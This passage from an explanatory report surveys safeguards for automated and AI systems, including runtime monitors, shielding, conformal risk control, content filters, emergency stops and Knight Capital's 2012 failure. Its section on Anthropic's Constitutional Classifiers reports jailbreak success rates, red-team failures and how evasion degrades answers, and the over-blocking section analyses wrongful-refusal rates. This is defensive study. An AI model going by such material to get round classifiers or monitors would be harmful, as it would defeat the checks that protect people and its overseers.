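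But the proof is only as reliable as its model of the physical world. On a wet floor that halves the braking force, the robot needs 4 metres to stop. It would still begin braking 2.2 metres from the shelf and hit it at about 1.3 metres per second, even though the monitor's code was correct.

Automatic ground-collision avoidance, or Auto GCAS, is a working example on F-16 fighter jets, with the pilot in place of the complex controller. The monitor predicts the aircraft's path, and if the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the backup performs a preset manoeuvre, rolling the aircraft and pulling up. This works even if the pilot has lost consciousness. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, so a system that took over too early would interfere with normal flying. Waiting until the last moment at which the manoeuvre still works reduces this interference but leaves less room for error in the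 prediction.

Some designs adjust the controls gradually instead of switching all at once. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes putting one such method, control barrier functions, on the VISTA F-16, an experimental jet. In general, this kind of filter changes the requested command only as much as needed to keep the aircraft inside a mathematically defined safe region. This is less disruptive than a full takeover, but engineers still have to define the region correctly.

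Shielding applies a similar idea to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. The designer writes the safety rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, such as "never choose this action three times in a row". An algorithm builds a separate program, the shield, from that rule and a simplified model of the system's surroundings. When the system picks an action that would break the rule, the shield substitutes a safe one. In one example from *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the shield replaces the chosen action with a right turn.

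*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), the original work, found that shields improved learning performance in most of its experiments. Engineers can use a shield with a network whose inner workings nobody understands, because the shield depends on the network's inputs and outputs. The main drawback is that someone must supply at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when. The paper argues that this is unavoidable whenever safety depends on the situation, which seems right.

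That requirement limits how far these methods can help the bank. A shield could enforce "never approve a loan until staff have confirmed the income" by turning an early approval into a referral. A monitor could also keep the day's total lending below $3 million by handing decisions over to staff at $2.95 million, since one more loan could add $50,000. If two servers approve loans at the same time, it would have to hand over at $2.9 million. Nobody can write a comparable rule for "never refuse a sound applicant", because nothing the program can measure at the time shows whether a refusal is wrong.

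### Referring uncertain cases to staff

Where no clear boundary exists, the bank can use the system's uncertainty to choose which cases to refer. In selective prediction, the system decides a case only when its confidence score is above a threshold and refers the rest to staff. A higher threshold means fewer wrong automatic decisions but more work for staff. At the bank, referring 30% of applications would mean 120 cases a day, which would take 40 hours of staff time at 20 minutes each.

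A model's stated confidence is often wrong, so a rule that lets the system decide whenever it is 95% confident is unreliable. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) describes how to set the threshold from evidence instead. The method treats the model as a black box and needs only a set of cases with known answers, called the calibration set.

For each case, the bank defines a loss. The simplest choice is 1 if the system decides the case automatically and gets it wrong, and 0 if it gets it right or refers it. Let n be the number of calibration cases, B the largest possible loss and α the highest average loss the bank will accept. The bank then chooses the least strict threshold at which

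(n × observed average loss + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

Suppose the bank has 499 calibration cases and sets α at 0.05. Since B is 1 and n times the average loss is the number of wrong automatic decisions, the rule becomes (errors + 1)/500 ≤ 0.05. With 24 errors the result is 0.05, which passes. With 25 it is 0.052, so the bank must raise the threshold. The bank starts with a threshold high enough that staff handle every case, then lowers it as long as the calibration set contains no more than 24 wrong automatic decisions.

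The extra B allows for the next applicant, whose result the bank cannot know. If the bank did know it, it could pick the least strict threshold that kept the average loss over all 500 cases at or below 5%. If the new case is equally likely to be any of the 500, its expected loss at that threshold is also at most 5%. In practice, the bank assumes the worst about the new case, so it picks a threshold at least as strict. A stricter threshold never increases the loss, so the expected loss for the new case is still at most 5%.

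This caution has a large effect when the calibration set is small. With 18 cases and no errors, the rule gives 1/19, or 5.3%, which is above the 5% limit, so the bank would have to refer every case to staff. It needs at least 19 cases before it can automate any decisions. With 499 cases the effect is small. If the cases are independent and the confidence scores vary continuously, the expected error rate is between 4.6% and 5%.

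In one experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues applied the rule to a model that outlines polyps in images of the gut. They used 1,000 calibration images and aimed to miss, on average, no more than 10% of a polyp's area. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the model missed 9.87% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points.

### What the 5% guarantee leaves out

That spread matters because the guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new cases (*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, 2024), and the bank has only one calibration set. If the bank sets its threshold to allow 24 errors among its 499 calibration cases, there is a nearly even chance that its true error rate is above 5%, although it is unlikely to be far above. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%, the bank could allow only 16 errors. A regulator that wants assurance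 about one bank should ask for this stricter limit.

The 5% target also measures wrong automatic decisions as a share of all applications, including those referred to staff. If the system decides only 40% of applications, up to 12.5% of its decisions could be wrong while the bank still meets the target. A customer who gets an automatic refusal would probably care more about the error rate among automatic decisions, but a rule that states only "an error rate below 5%" lets the bank report the lower figure.

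The guarantee also does not limit the error rate to 5% in every group. Suppose a tenth of applicants are self-employed, and the system wrongly decides 23% of their applications but 3% of everyone else's. The overall error rate is 0.1 × 23% + 0.9 × 3% = 5%. The bank has met its target, but self-employed applicants are nearly eight times as likely to get a wrong automatic decision. The bank could calibrate a separate threshold for each group, but it would need enough cases from each one and would have to know which group an applicant belongs to.

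In the same example, the guarantee can fail under drift. If layoffs push more people into self-employment and the self-employed come to make up 30% of applicants, the overall rate rises to 9% without any change to the model or the threshold. This happens because the method assumes that calibration cases and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, which is no longer true after the layoffs.

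Angelopoulos and colleagues offer a partial remedy. If only the mix of applicants has changed, the bank can give calibration cases from the growing group more weight and choose a new threshold. This works only if the chance of repayment for a given kind of applicant stays the same, so it would not help in a recession. They also prove a general limit on the harm from drift, but it adds up the differences between the new case and every calibration case. With 499 cases, a difference of 1% for each adds almost 5 to a loss that cannot exceed 1, so the limit is of no use to the bank. A simpler bound is more useful if the calibration cases are independent draws from one population and new applicants come from another. The expected error rate can then rise by no more than the largest difference between the two populations in the probability of any event. With a 1% difference, the expected error rate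 would be at most 6%. The bank would still have to estimate that difference, which is a task for anomaly detection.

A threshold calibrated on a bank's old loan records may not suit all future applicants, even before conditions change. The bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so the records leave out everyone it turned down. It could avoid this by picking 499 applications at random and having experienced staff decide each one carefully. The system would then be counted as wrong whenever it disagreed with the staff, who also make mistakes.

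The rule also depends on the loss never rising as the threshold gets stricter. The number of wrong automatic decisions meets this condition, because a referral can remove an error but cannot add one. The error rate among automatic decisions, however, can rise. If 1 of 10 automatic decisions is wrong and a stricter threshold refers 5 of the correct ones, the rate goes up from 10% to 20%. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this condition, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum.

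They also suggest treating the loss at each threshold as the worst loss at that threshold or any stricter one, a repair that *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) restates. This restores the guarantee but can force the bank to refer far more cases than it needs to. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) instead shows that the guarantee depends on stability, roughly meaning that one extra case has little effect on the chosen threshold, and that a loss that never rises is one way to achieve that stability. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) deals with a related problem in systems that act, where a more cautious setting does not always lower the expected loss.

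This condition becomes a problem once the bank counts the harm of making applicants wait for staff. Suppose each referral carries a loss of 0.1 for the delay. Sending everyone to staff then produces an average loss of 0.1, twice the target, so the strictest setting no longer meets the target and the guarantee does not apply. The bank could instead leave delay out of the formula and limit waiting times separately. If its staff can handle only 60 referrals a day and the threshold produces 120, the bank will have to hire more people, improve the model or accept fewer applications.

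## Content filters for generative AI

The bank's server can check a loan against a $50,000 ceiling because every loan has an amount, but a paragraph or a picture has no such number. If the bank adds a chatbot that answers customers' questions, it needs a content filter, a program that estimates how likely a piece of text is to cause harm and then blocks it, changes it or lets it through. Companies put similar filters around the language and image models they offer to the public, and some governments now require them.

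### From request to answer

An input filter checks the user's request before the model answers it, and an output filter checks what the model produces. The bank needs both. An input filter could block a request for help forging a payslip. But a customer who asks an innocent question about fees could still receive somebody else's account details, and only an output filter could catch that.

The simplest filter is a list of forbidden words. It is fast and easy to inspect, but it ignores context. If "forge" is on the list, the filter blocks a blacksmith who wants a loan to expand his forge, and it misses a fraudster who asks how to "adjust" a payslip. Developers therefore often add a classifier, a model trained on labelled examples to score each text. The filter acts if the score is above a threshold.

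The filter can do something milder than refuse. It can rewrite an answer by masking an account number, refer the user to a person or a helpline, or let the text through and log it for staff to review. The bank might log requests that score above 0.3, refer those above 0.6 to staff and block those above 0.9.

Output filters also have a timing problem, because chatbots usually display an answer while the model is still writing it. A filter that waits for the whole answer delays every user, while one that checks during writing may stop the answer after the user has read the harmful part. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that checks the answer in small batches of tokens, which are words or parts of words. An image service can more easily check the finished picture before displaying it.

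### Setting the threshold

Suppose a public chatbot receives a million requests a day, and 1,000 of them ask for help with something seriously harmful. The table compares three thresholds, using invented figures.

| Block if the score is above | Harmful requests blocked | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests refused | Share of refusals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 700 | 300 | 500 | 42% |
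| 0.5 | 900 | 100 | 4,000 | 82% |
| 0.2 | 980 | 20 | 30,000 | 97% |

At a threshold of 0.5, the filter wrongly refuses only 0.4% of harmless requests, yet four out of five refusals are mistakes because harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 produces about 18 extra wrong refusals for each extra harmful request blocked, and lowering it further to 0.2 produces 325.

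Whether 325 wrong refusals are too many depends on the harm. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, M the cost of missing a harmful request and R the cost of refusing a harmless one. Blocking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × R, and answering has an expected cost of p × M. Blocking is therefore the better choice when

p > R / (R + M)

If missing harmful content is 9 times as bad as wrongly refusing harmless content, the filter should block anything with more than a 10% probability of being harmful. If it is 999 times as bad, the threshold should be 0.1%. Help with a nerve agent is far worse than a rude joke, so using one threshold for every subject makes little sense. These thresholds apply to true probabilities, so developers must first calibrate the classifier's scores against known cases.

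Developers often hold one error rate fixed and measure the other. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds for several of their filters so that each would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. They then paid people to try to get past the filters.

### China's numerical standard

China probably has the most exact specification for both errors. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (GB/T 45654-2025) took effect on 1 November 2025. It covers services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public, and is aimed mainly at those that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. It lists 31 risks in five groups, including political content, discrimination, commercial violations and harm to other people's rights.

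| What the provider must build | Minimum contents | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword library | 10,000 keywords covering 17 risks, with weekly updates | None by sample | None |
| Questions that test for unsafe content | 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks, with monthly updates | People check the answers to at least 1,000 random questions, and software checks at least 1,000 | At least 90% of answers are safe |
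| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions covering 17 risks, with monthly updates | At least 300 random questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 questions on subjects such as history, culture, gender and health, with monthly updates | At least 300 random questions | At most 5% refused |

Unusually, the standard also tests for unnecessary refusals (last row), because a model that refused everything could pass every other test.

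With the minimum samples, a model can pass despite giving 100 unsafe answers to 1,000 test questions, answering 15 of the 300 questions it should refuse, and refusing 15 of the 300 it should answer. A million requests as risky as the test questions could produce 100,000 unsafe answers, but ordinary traffic is much less risky. If 1,000 of a million requests are forbidden, a model at the limit would answer 50 of them. If it also refused 5% of the other 999,000, it would wrongly refuse almost 50,000 permitted requests, and 98% of its refusals would be mistakes. The true number of wrong refusals is probably much lower, because the permitted test questions concentrate on sensitive subjects that few people ask a chatbot about, such as heroic martyrs.

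The 90% mark also applies to the model's unprocessed output. An output filter may catch some unsafe answers before users see them, but the standard sets no pass mark for the model and filter together.

A model can pass overall while failing completely on one subject. The bank of forbidden questions needs only 20 on terrorism and extremism out of 500, so a random sample of 300 would contain about 12 of them. A model could answer all 12 and still pass if it answered no more than 3 of the other forbidden questions. A separate pass mark for each serious risk would prevent this, but each risk would then need a larger sample.

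Despite its numerical targets, the standard has limited legal force. The State Administration for Market Regulation classes it as "recommended". The 90% mark is in the main text, but the refusal rates and the sizes of the question banks appear in an appendix marked "for reference". On refusals, the main text requires only that the model refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously try to draw out illegal content, and answer all others. Officials can use the standard when they register and test services, so companies probably treat it as more than advice. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated the standard, considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how quickly they update their models.

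### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

The AI company Anthropic has published detailed results for filters meant to stop people from getting help from its Claude models with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version, in which one classifier checked the request and another checked the answer as the model wrote it. The developers began with a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what the model may discuss. For example, Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemical weapons agents. The developers used these rules to generate many artificial examples and trained the classifiers on them. When a new danger appears, they can change the rules and generate new examples without waiting for real misuse.

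The first version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers cut the success rate of attempts to get around Claude's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. It also needed 23.7% more computing and refused an extra 0.38% of harmless requests. That refusal rate was an improvement on the prototype's, which Anthropic reported was too high.

A 4.4% success rate per attempt still gives a persistent user a good chance of getting past the filter. If attempts were independent, a user who tried 16 times would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, since people learn from failures and a good filter may block every variation of the same approach. Still, a filter works better if the service also limits repeated attempts. The Chinese standard requires providers to set and publish rules for suspending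 service to users who keep entering illegal material.

The 2026 version judges each answer together with the question. "Yes, you can mix those" is harmless after a question about paint colours and possibly dangerous after one about cleaning products. Judging them together caught more misuse, but the classifier cost about 50% more to run than the earlier pair.

To reduce that compute, Cunningham and colleagues put a classifier that needs less compute in front of one that needs more. In an intermediate version, the first classifier checked every conversation, using about a third of the compute the second would need, and passed on roughly 10%. The total was therefore about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the second classifier on everything. Many false alarms from the first classifier are acceptable because each leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

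The final version replaces the cheap classifier with a probe, a very small classifier that uses numbers the language model already computes as it writes. At token t, its score is

score = σ(w · ψₜ + b)

Here ψₜ is the list of the model's internal values at that token, w is a list of weights learned from examples, b is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The model has already computed its internal values, so the probe adds little computing. During training, the developers average the value inside the brackets over several consecutive tokens so that one odd word does not make a whole answer look harmful. For example, if four tokens have values of −4, −4, 6 and −4, the third alone would score almost 1, but the average of −1.5 gives a score of 0.18. When the probe flags a conversation, a second stage combines a probe with a separate classifier to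 make the final decision.

Over a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, this system refused 0.05% of harmless requests. Anthropic estimates that it adds about 1% to computing costs. The company also had people try to defeat each version of the system.

| System | Attempts | High-risk failures | Failures per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 19 |
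| One classifier that sees question and answer | 226,000 | 2 | 9 |
| Cheap classifier, then expensive classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 9 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 198,000 | 1 | 5 |

A high-risk failure means that one strategy got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The rates in the table are not comparable to the earlier 4.4%, which came from a different kind of test.

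There is stronger evidence that the final system reduces computing and refusals than that it improves security. If it were no more secure than the separate classifiers, there would still be about a 12% chance of testers finding at most one failure in 198,000 attempts. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on the final system without finding a strategy that worked on all eight questions. However, experts outside the paid programme used substantial effort and automated tools to find strategies that worked across the dangerous subjects against the third system in the table. Anthropic says no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences.

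A filter can still reduce harm when someone evades it, because evasion often makes the model's answers worse. Two evasion strategies lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74% to 49% and 32%. Cunningham and colleagues warn that future strategies may degrade answers less, so a regulator should not count on this effect.

### The EU ban on "nudification" apps

In the EU, the legality of an image generator depends on its filters. The AI Act has prohibited AI-generated sexual or intimate content made without consent, as well as child sexual abuse material, since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the legal text of the Digital Omnibus, contains the wording of the ban.

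A provider breaks the ban by releasing a system intended to make such material. It can also break the ban by releasing a general image generator if users can repeatedly produce the material without significant technical changes, the provider could reasonably foresee this, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report. A provider may therefore be unable to sell an ordinary image generator that can produce realistic nudity if its safeguards are inadequate.

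The regulation's introduction lists filters as a possible safeguard, along with cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse and restricting how people use it. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. They must also account for foreseeable attempts to bypass them. Unlike the Chinese standard, the regulation gives no percentage, so a provider whose filter misses 1 request in 1,000 cannot tell from the text whether that is good enough. Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that the Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, so the ban began before providers had final guidance.

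A classifier can learn to recognise nudity or a real person's face, but consent is difficult to check because the picture does not show whether that person agreed. Under the regulation, providers of systems intended to make intimate images with consent are expected to collect proof of it. For a general service, refusing every request to undress a real person will probably be simpler, but this also blocks some lawful uses. The ban does not cover cartoonish images, nudes of unidentifiable people, or certain medical uses.

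Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €700 million. For small and medium-sized firms the lower figure applies, so one with a turnover of €1 million would face at most €70,000.

A filtering duty works on companies that want to obey the law. Developers of apps built to undress people have no reason to install a filter, so authorities have to find and shut down the apps. Nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU about a day after the ban began, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026). That is too soon to judge enforcement, but better filters at mainstream companies would not have changed the result.

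### California's duties for companion chatbots

The California Legislature's *CA SB243* covers companion chatbots, which people use for conversation and emotional support. An operator may not let such a chatbot talk to users unless the operator maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include a message that refers users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a suicide hotline. The operator must also publish details of the protocol on its website.

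The right threshold depends on what the chatbot does when the filter is triggered. If it shows a hotline number to somebody who was only quoting a sad song, that person loses a few seconds, so R in the earlier formula is very small. Ending the conversation is much riskier, because a false alarm could cut off a lonely person who wanted to talk, and even a correct alarm could leave someone in danger without an answer. An operator should therefore probably use a low threshold for showing the hotline number and a higher one for ending the conversation.

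The law sets no accuracy requirement. An operator whose classifier missed a third of suicidal messages could argue that it maintained a protocol, and a court would have to decide whether the protocol was good enough. From 1 July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on their protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts, and the office will publish data from the reports, according to a bill summary from the California Legislature (2025). An earlier version of the bill required outside audits. According to the Legislature's analysis, amendments replaced these with self-reporting, and the bill lost some support as a result.

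Lawsuits may partly fill this gap. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* explains that people injured by a violation can seek damages of at least $1,000, a court order and their legal fees. But a user is unlikely to know how often a filter fails for other people, so lawsuits will tend to arise from the worst individual cases rather than from a mediocre classifier that fails many people less visibly.

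### Over-blocking and censorship

Critics argue that mandatory filters make companies refuse too much. The incentives support this concern, because a provider in the EU risks a large fine if its filter misses prohibited images, but the ban doesn't penalize refusing lawful ones. However, filters are getting more precise, and Anthropic's fall from 0.38% to 0.05% is good evidence of that. Customers can also leave a service that refuses them too often.

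A filter that wrongly refuses an average of 0.05% of requests can still refuse far more of a small group's questions. Suppose all 500 wrong refusals in a million requests fall on 5,000 questions from chemistry students and nurses. Those users would have 10% of their questions wrongly refused. A regulator that requires a filter should therefore set a maximum rate of wrong refusals, as the Chinese standard does, and measure that rate among the people who most often ask legitimate questions about the filtered subject.

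The Chinese standard also shows how a government can use precise filtering rules for censorship. Its forbidden categories include harming the national image, undermining social stability and trying to overthrow the socialist system. The questions a model must not refuse include some about China's political system and its heroic martyrs, so a provider cannot pass by blocking all political topics. A separate test for unsafe answers covers the same political risks, so together the two tests probably push models towards approved answers as well as refusals.

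Defenders of the EU ban would reply that it is much narrower. The EU accepts that the ban interferes with freedom of expression but considers this justified, because it covers realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent and requires only reasonable safeguards from general-purpose tools. This is a convincing defence of the ban, but it would not justify a rule against "false and harmful information", another of the Chinese categories, because whoever runs the filter would have to decide which disputed claims are false. The same classifiers can enforce either rule, so the main protection against censorship has to be a narrow legal definition that can be challenged in court.

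### Languages and open-weight models

A filter that works well in English may work badly in a language its developers had few examples of. The Chinese standard requires the question banks to cover every language a service supports, but it doesn't set a pass mark for each language. If a service supports ten languages equally, a sample of 300 forbidden questions contains about 30 in each. The model could answer half the questions in one language and still pass if it refused all the rest. The standard sets no language requirement for the keyword library.

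Developers can now generate artificial training examples cheaply in many languages. This should help, but people fluent in each language still need to check the examples and the results, especially for slang and indirect references to suicide. A company that cannot arrange these checks for a language could restrict the chatbot's riskier functions in that language until it can.

Open-weight models are harder to safeguard because their developers publish the trained parameters, and anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy without a separate filter. Determined users can often undo safety training too. A government order to withdraw the model would not remove copies people had already downloaded.

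The EU divides responsibility between developers and users. The developer's safeguards must withstand foreseeable evasion that needs no significant technical modification, so a filter that users can switch off in the settings would probably not be enough. When people get around the safeguards, the developer must take corrective measures that are reasonable for the way it released the model. Anyone who removes the safeguards to make prohibited images also breaks the ban. This seems fair, but the authorities would have to identify a person who may be working offline on a home computer.

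China's standard has a related rule for models that run on phones and other devices. The device must check generated content locally with tools such as a keyword library, keep safety logs, and update its filter when it connects to the internet. This works if the manufacturer controls the software. But a phone that stays offline keeps its old keyword list, and the rule does little about someone who copies an open-weight model to a computer that lacks the required module.

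## How an emergency stop is built and tested

A faulty update can spoil every decision without breaking any output limit, and then someone has to stop the whole system. Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act provides for this with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state.

The text published by the European Commission adds little to this. It sets no time limit for the halt and does not specify who may order it, what takes over the work, how often the stop must be tested or what must happen before a restart. The duty applies only "as appropriate and proportionate". Under Article 14(3), the provider can either build the measure into the system or identify one for the deployer to carry out. The bank might therefore buy scoring software that has no stop button but comes with instructions for the bank's engineers to revoke its access to the loan server. That could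 be a good emergency stop if someone at the bank has tested it.

The German engineering association VDE points out in *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026) that the deployer has a matching duty to suspend use if risks or malfunctions arise. A European standard on human oversight, EN 18229-1, should eventually provide more detail, but it was still in development in February 2026. Machine safety already has detailed rules for emergency stops, and much of their content also applies to software.

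### Three ways of stopping

Control Design's *Standards and options for e-stops* warns against confusing an emergency stop with a stop category. An emergency stop is a safety function that a person starts with a single action, and ISO 13850 covers its design. The stop category describes how the machine then comes to rest. IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories.

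| Category | What happens to the machine | A software equivalent at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It loses power immediately | The loan server cuts the system's access in the middle of an application |
| 1 | It stops under control, then loses power | The system finishes the current application, then loses access |
| 2 | It stops under control and keeps its power | The system stops deciding but keeps its access |

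A heavy roller may coast for a minute if its power is cut but stop within seconds if its motor brakes it, so cutting the power immediately is not always the safest choice. Schneider Electric advises choosing the stop category based on the risk assessment. Category 2, which leaves the power on after the stop, suits machines that need power to stay safe. According to *Stop Categories*, ISO 13850 and IEC 60204-1 do not allow it for emergency stops because a machine that still has power can still hurt someone. A Canadian standard does allow it.

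At the bank, a category 0 stop could interrupt the system after it has paid out a loan but before it has recorded the contract. The bank could use a category 1 stop instead, or make the payment and the record a single "atomic" operation, which happens completely or not at all. A category 2 stop is fine for routine maintenance, but in an emergency it depends on a faulty program carrying out an instruction. The bank's emergency stop should therefore end by removing the system's access.

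### Safe states and reduced service

ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) defines a safe state as one that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. It classes all other states as unsafe, including uncertain ones.

By this definition, the bank's queue of undecided applications is safe for only a limited time. If 400 applications arrive each day and staff can decide 120 of them, the queue grows by 280 a day. After ten working days, 2,800 people are waiting, and some may have missed a rent payment or lost a house purchase. The bank should set a limit on the queue, such as three days, and arrange for extra staff to take over after that.

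Some systems cannot simply halt, because an aircraft still has to be flown and a diabetic patient still needs insulin. These systems need a reduced service, such as a basic autopilot that holds the aircraft level or a pump that returns to a preset dose. The fallback must be automatic if a person cannot take over before inaction becomes dangerous. The bank has days, so it can rely on staff, but a pilot may have only seconds.

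Cloudflare, a company that handles internet traffic for many websites, made similar choices for its own services after two large outages in late 2025. A failing service now returns to its last working configuration where possible. Otherwise it either "fails open", letting traffic through with reduced functions, or "fails closed", blocking traffic. At the bank, loan approvals should fail closed, while a chatbot could fall back to a fixed page of opening hours.

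### From trigger to restart

A regulator could require a written specification for each part of the stop. The bank's might look like this:

| Part | Specification |
|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 40 automatic approvals in an hour, or a suspected fault that affects many applicants |
| Authority | Any duty manager can order a stop without asking anyone |
| Signal path | The loan server revokes the system's access, and the command does not pass through the AI system |
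| Action | The system finishes the current application and loses access, and the server holds all unpaid loans |
| Confirmation | A separate log shows no new automatic decisions for five minutes |
| Fallback | Staff decide urgent cases, and the rest wait for up to three days |
| Records | The bank keeps the inputs, scores, software version and stop commands |
| Restart | Engineers have found the cause and tested the repair, and two managers have signed |

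Stopping the system should be easier than restarting it. An unnecessary one-hour stop at the bank delays about 50 applications, while waiting an hour to stop during a real fault could result in 50 wrong decisions. The duty manager should therefore be able to stop the system on reasonable suspicion, before anyone has found the cause. Governments may also want the power to order a shutdown, which raises separate legal questions.

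The path that carries the stop signal must still work when the AI system fails. ISO/IEC describe a system as out of control if it can no longer receive or carry out instructions, for example because it has lost its connection or run out of computing resources. A stop command that the AI system has to process would fail in those conditions. VDE also expects providers to build in constraints that the system cannot override.

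Responders also need a separate access route. Cloudflare used its own security products to control access to its infrastructure, so a network-wide outage could lock engineers out of the tools they needed to fix it. It has since built backup access routes for 18 key services, and more than 200 staff took part in a drill on 7 April 2026.

Alternatively, the bank's loan server could accept automatic decisions only while it received a "continue" message every minute from a separate monitoring program. If the connection failed, automatic lending would stop without anyone having to send a command, but ordinary network faults would also stop it.

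The EU's Machinery Regulation covers physical machines and is much more detailed than Article 14. It requires an emergency stop to halt the dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating new risks, and to work in every operating mode. The emergency stop must also be able to stop connected equipment that would be dangerous if it kept running. At the bank, that includes the payment program, which might otherwise keep paying out loans that the faulty system had already approved.

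Releasing a machine's emergency stop must not restart the machine, only allow it to be restarted. Like the ISO/IEC safety guide, the regulation treats emergency stops as a backup to other safeguards. For machines that learn or change their own behaviour, manufacturers must enable the recording of data on safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year. The bank would need similar records to find applicants affected by a faulty update.

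### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because it could not quickly stop a faulty program. The US Securities and Exchange Commission describes the failure in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight had installed new code on the servers that sent customers' orders to the market, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that switched that function on. The function was supposed to stop trading once it had filled a customer's order, but engineers had moved the part that counted the shares in 2005, and nobody had tested the function again.

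When the market opened, 212 customer orders activated the old function, and it kept trading. In about 45 minutes it made more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold without owning them.

From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails about the error before trading opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. At the opening, senior staff saw a large position building in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block orders. At the average rate the unwanted positions grew, the account would have passed the limit in less than a second.

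Knight also had no program that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it, and no procedure for halting the router when it malfunctioned. The main risk monitor produced no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so the people watching it had to know them already. It also fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight did know how to build an automatic shutdown, since it had one for some strategies in one trading group.

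Knight's technology staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, so they tried to repair it while it was still trading. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers working correctly, which activated the old function on those servers as well. An earlier version is therefore a safe fallback only if someone has tested it under current conditions. Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under its market access rule (SEC, 2013).

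### The kill function in EU trading rules

EU Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which has applied since January 2018, covers many of the controls Knight lacked. It requires firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every trading venue. The firm must be able to trace each order to the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind it, so it can stop one faulty algorithm without cancelling all its orders. Compliance staff must always have access to the function or be able to contact someone who does.

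Cancelling orders does not undo completed trades, so Knight would still have owned billions of dollars of shares after pressing such a button. The regulation therefore also requires firms to have a plan for managing outstanding orders and positions, and to be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading.

Both the trader in charge and an independent risk control function must monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of an event. Under the companion rules for trading venues, also on EUR-Lex, alerts should be as close to instantaneous as technically possible. Knight's router would have made about 7,400 trades in five seconds, so a system that fast also needs limits that apply before it sends an order.

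The rules require staff to respond "in a timely manner" but set no deadline for deciding whether to stop. The firm must also have a policy for using the kill function. That policy is probably the best place to state which alerts justify a stop before anyone has found the cause, which would address Knight's main weakness. Firms must also test their emergency contact channels, including out-of-hours procedures.

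Each year the firm must assess its own systems and controls and correct any deficiencies. Internal auditors, if the firm has any, review the report, and senior management must approve it. The firm must also test whether its controls, including the kill function, can withstand twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. If the bank's busiest recent day brought 900 applications, it would need to test its stop with 1,800.

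A self-assessment can miss a risk if reviewers don't ask about it. In its initial review, Knight mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. It did not consider what would happen if the order router itself malfunctioned.

### How much harm a faster switch prevents

The number of decisions or actions that a fault can affect before the system stops is roughly

Exposure = rate × (time to detect + time to decide + time to halt)

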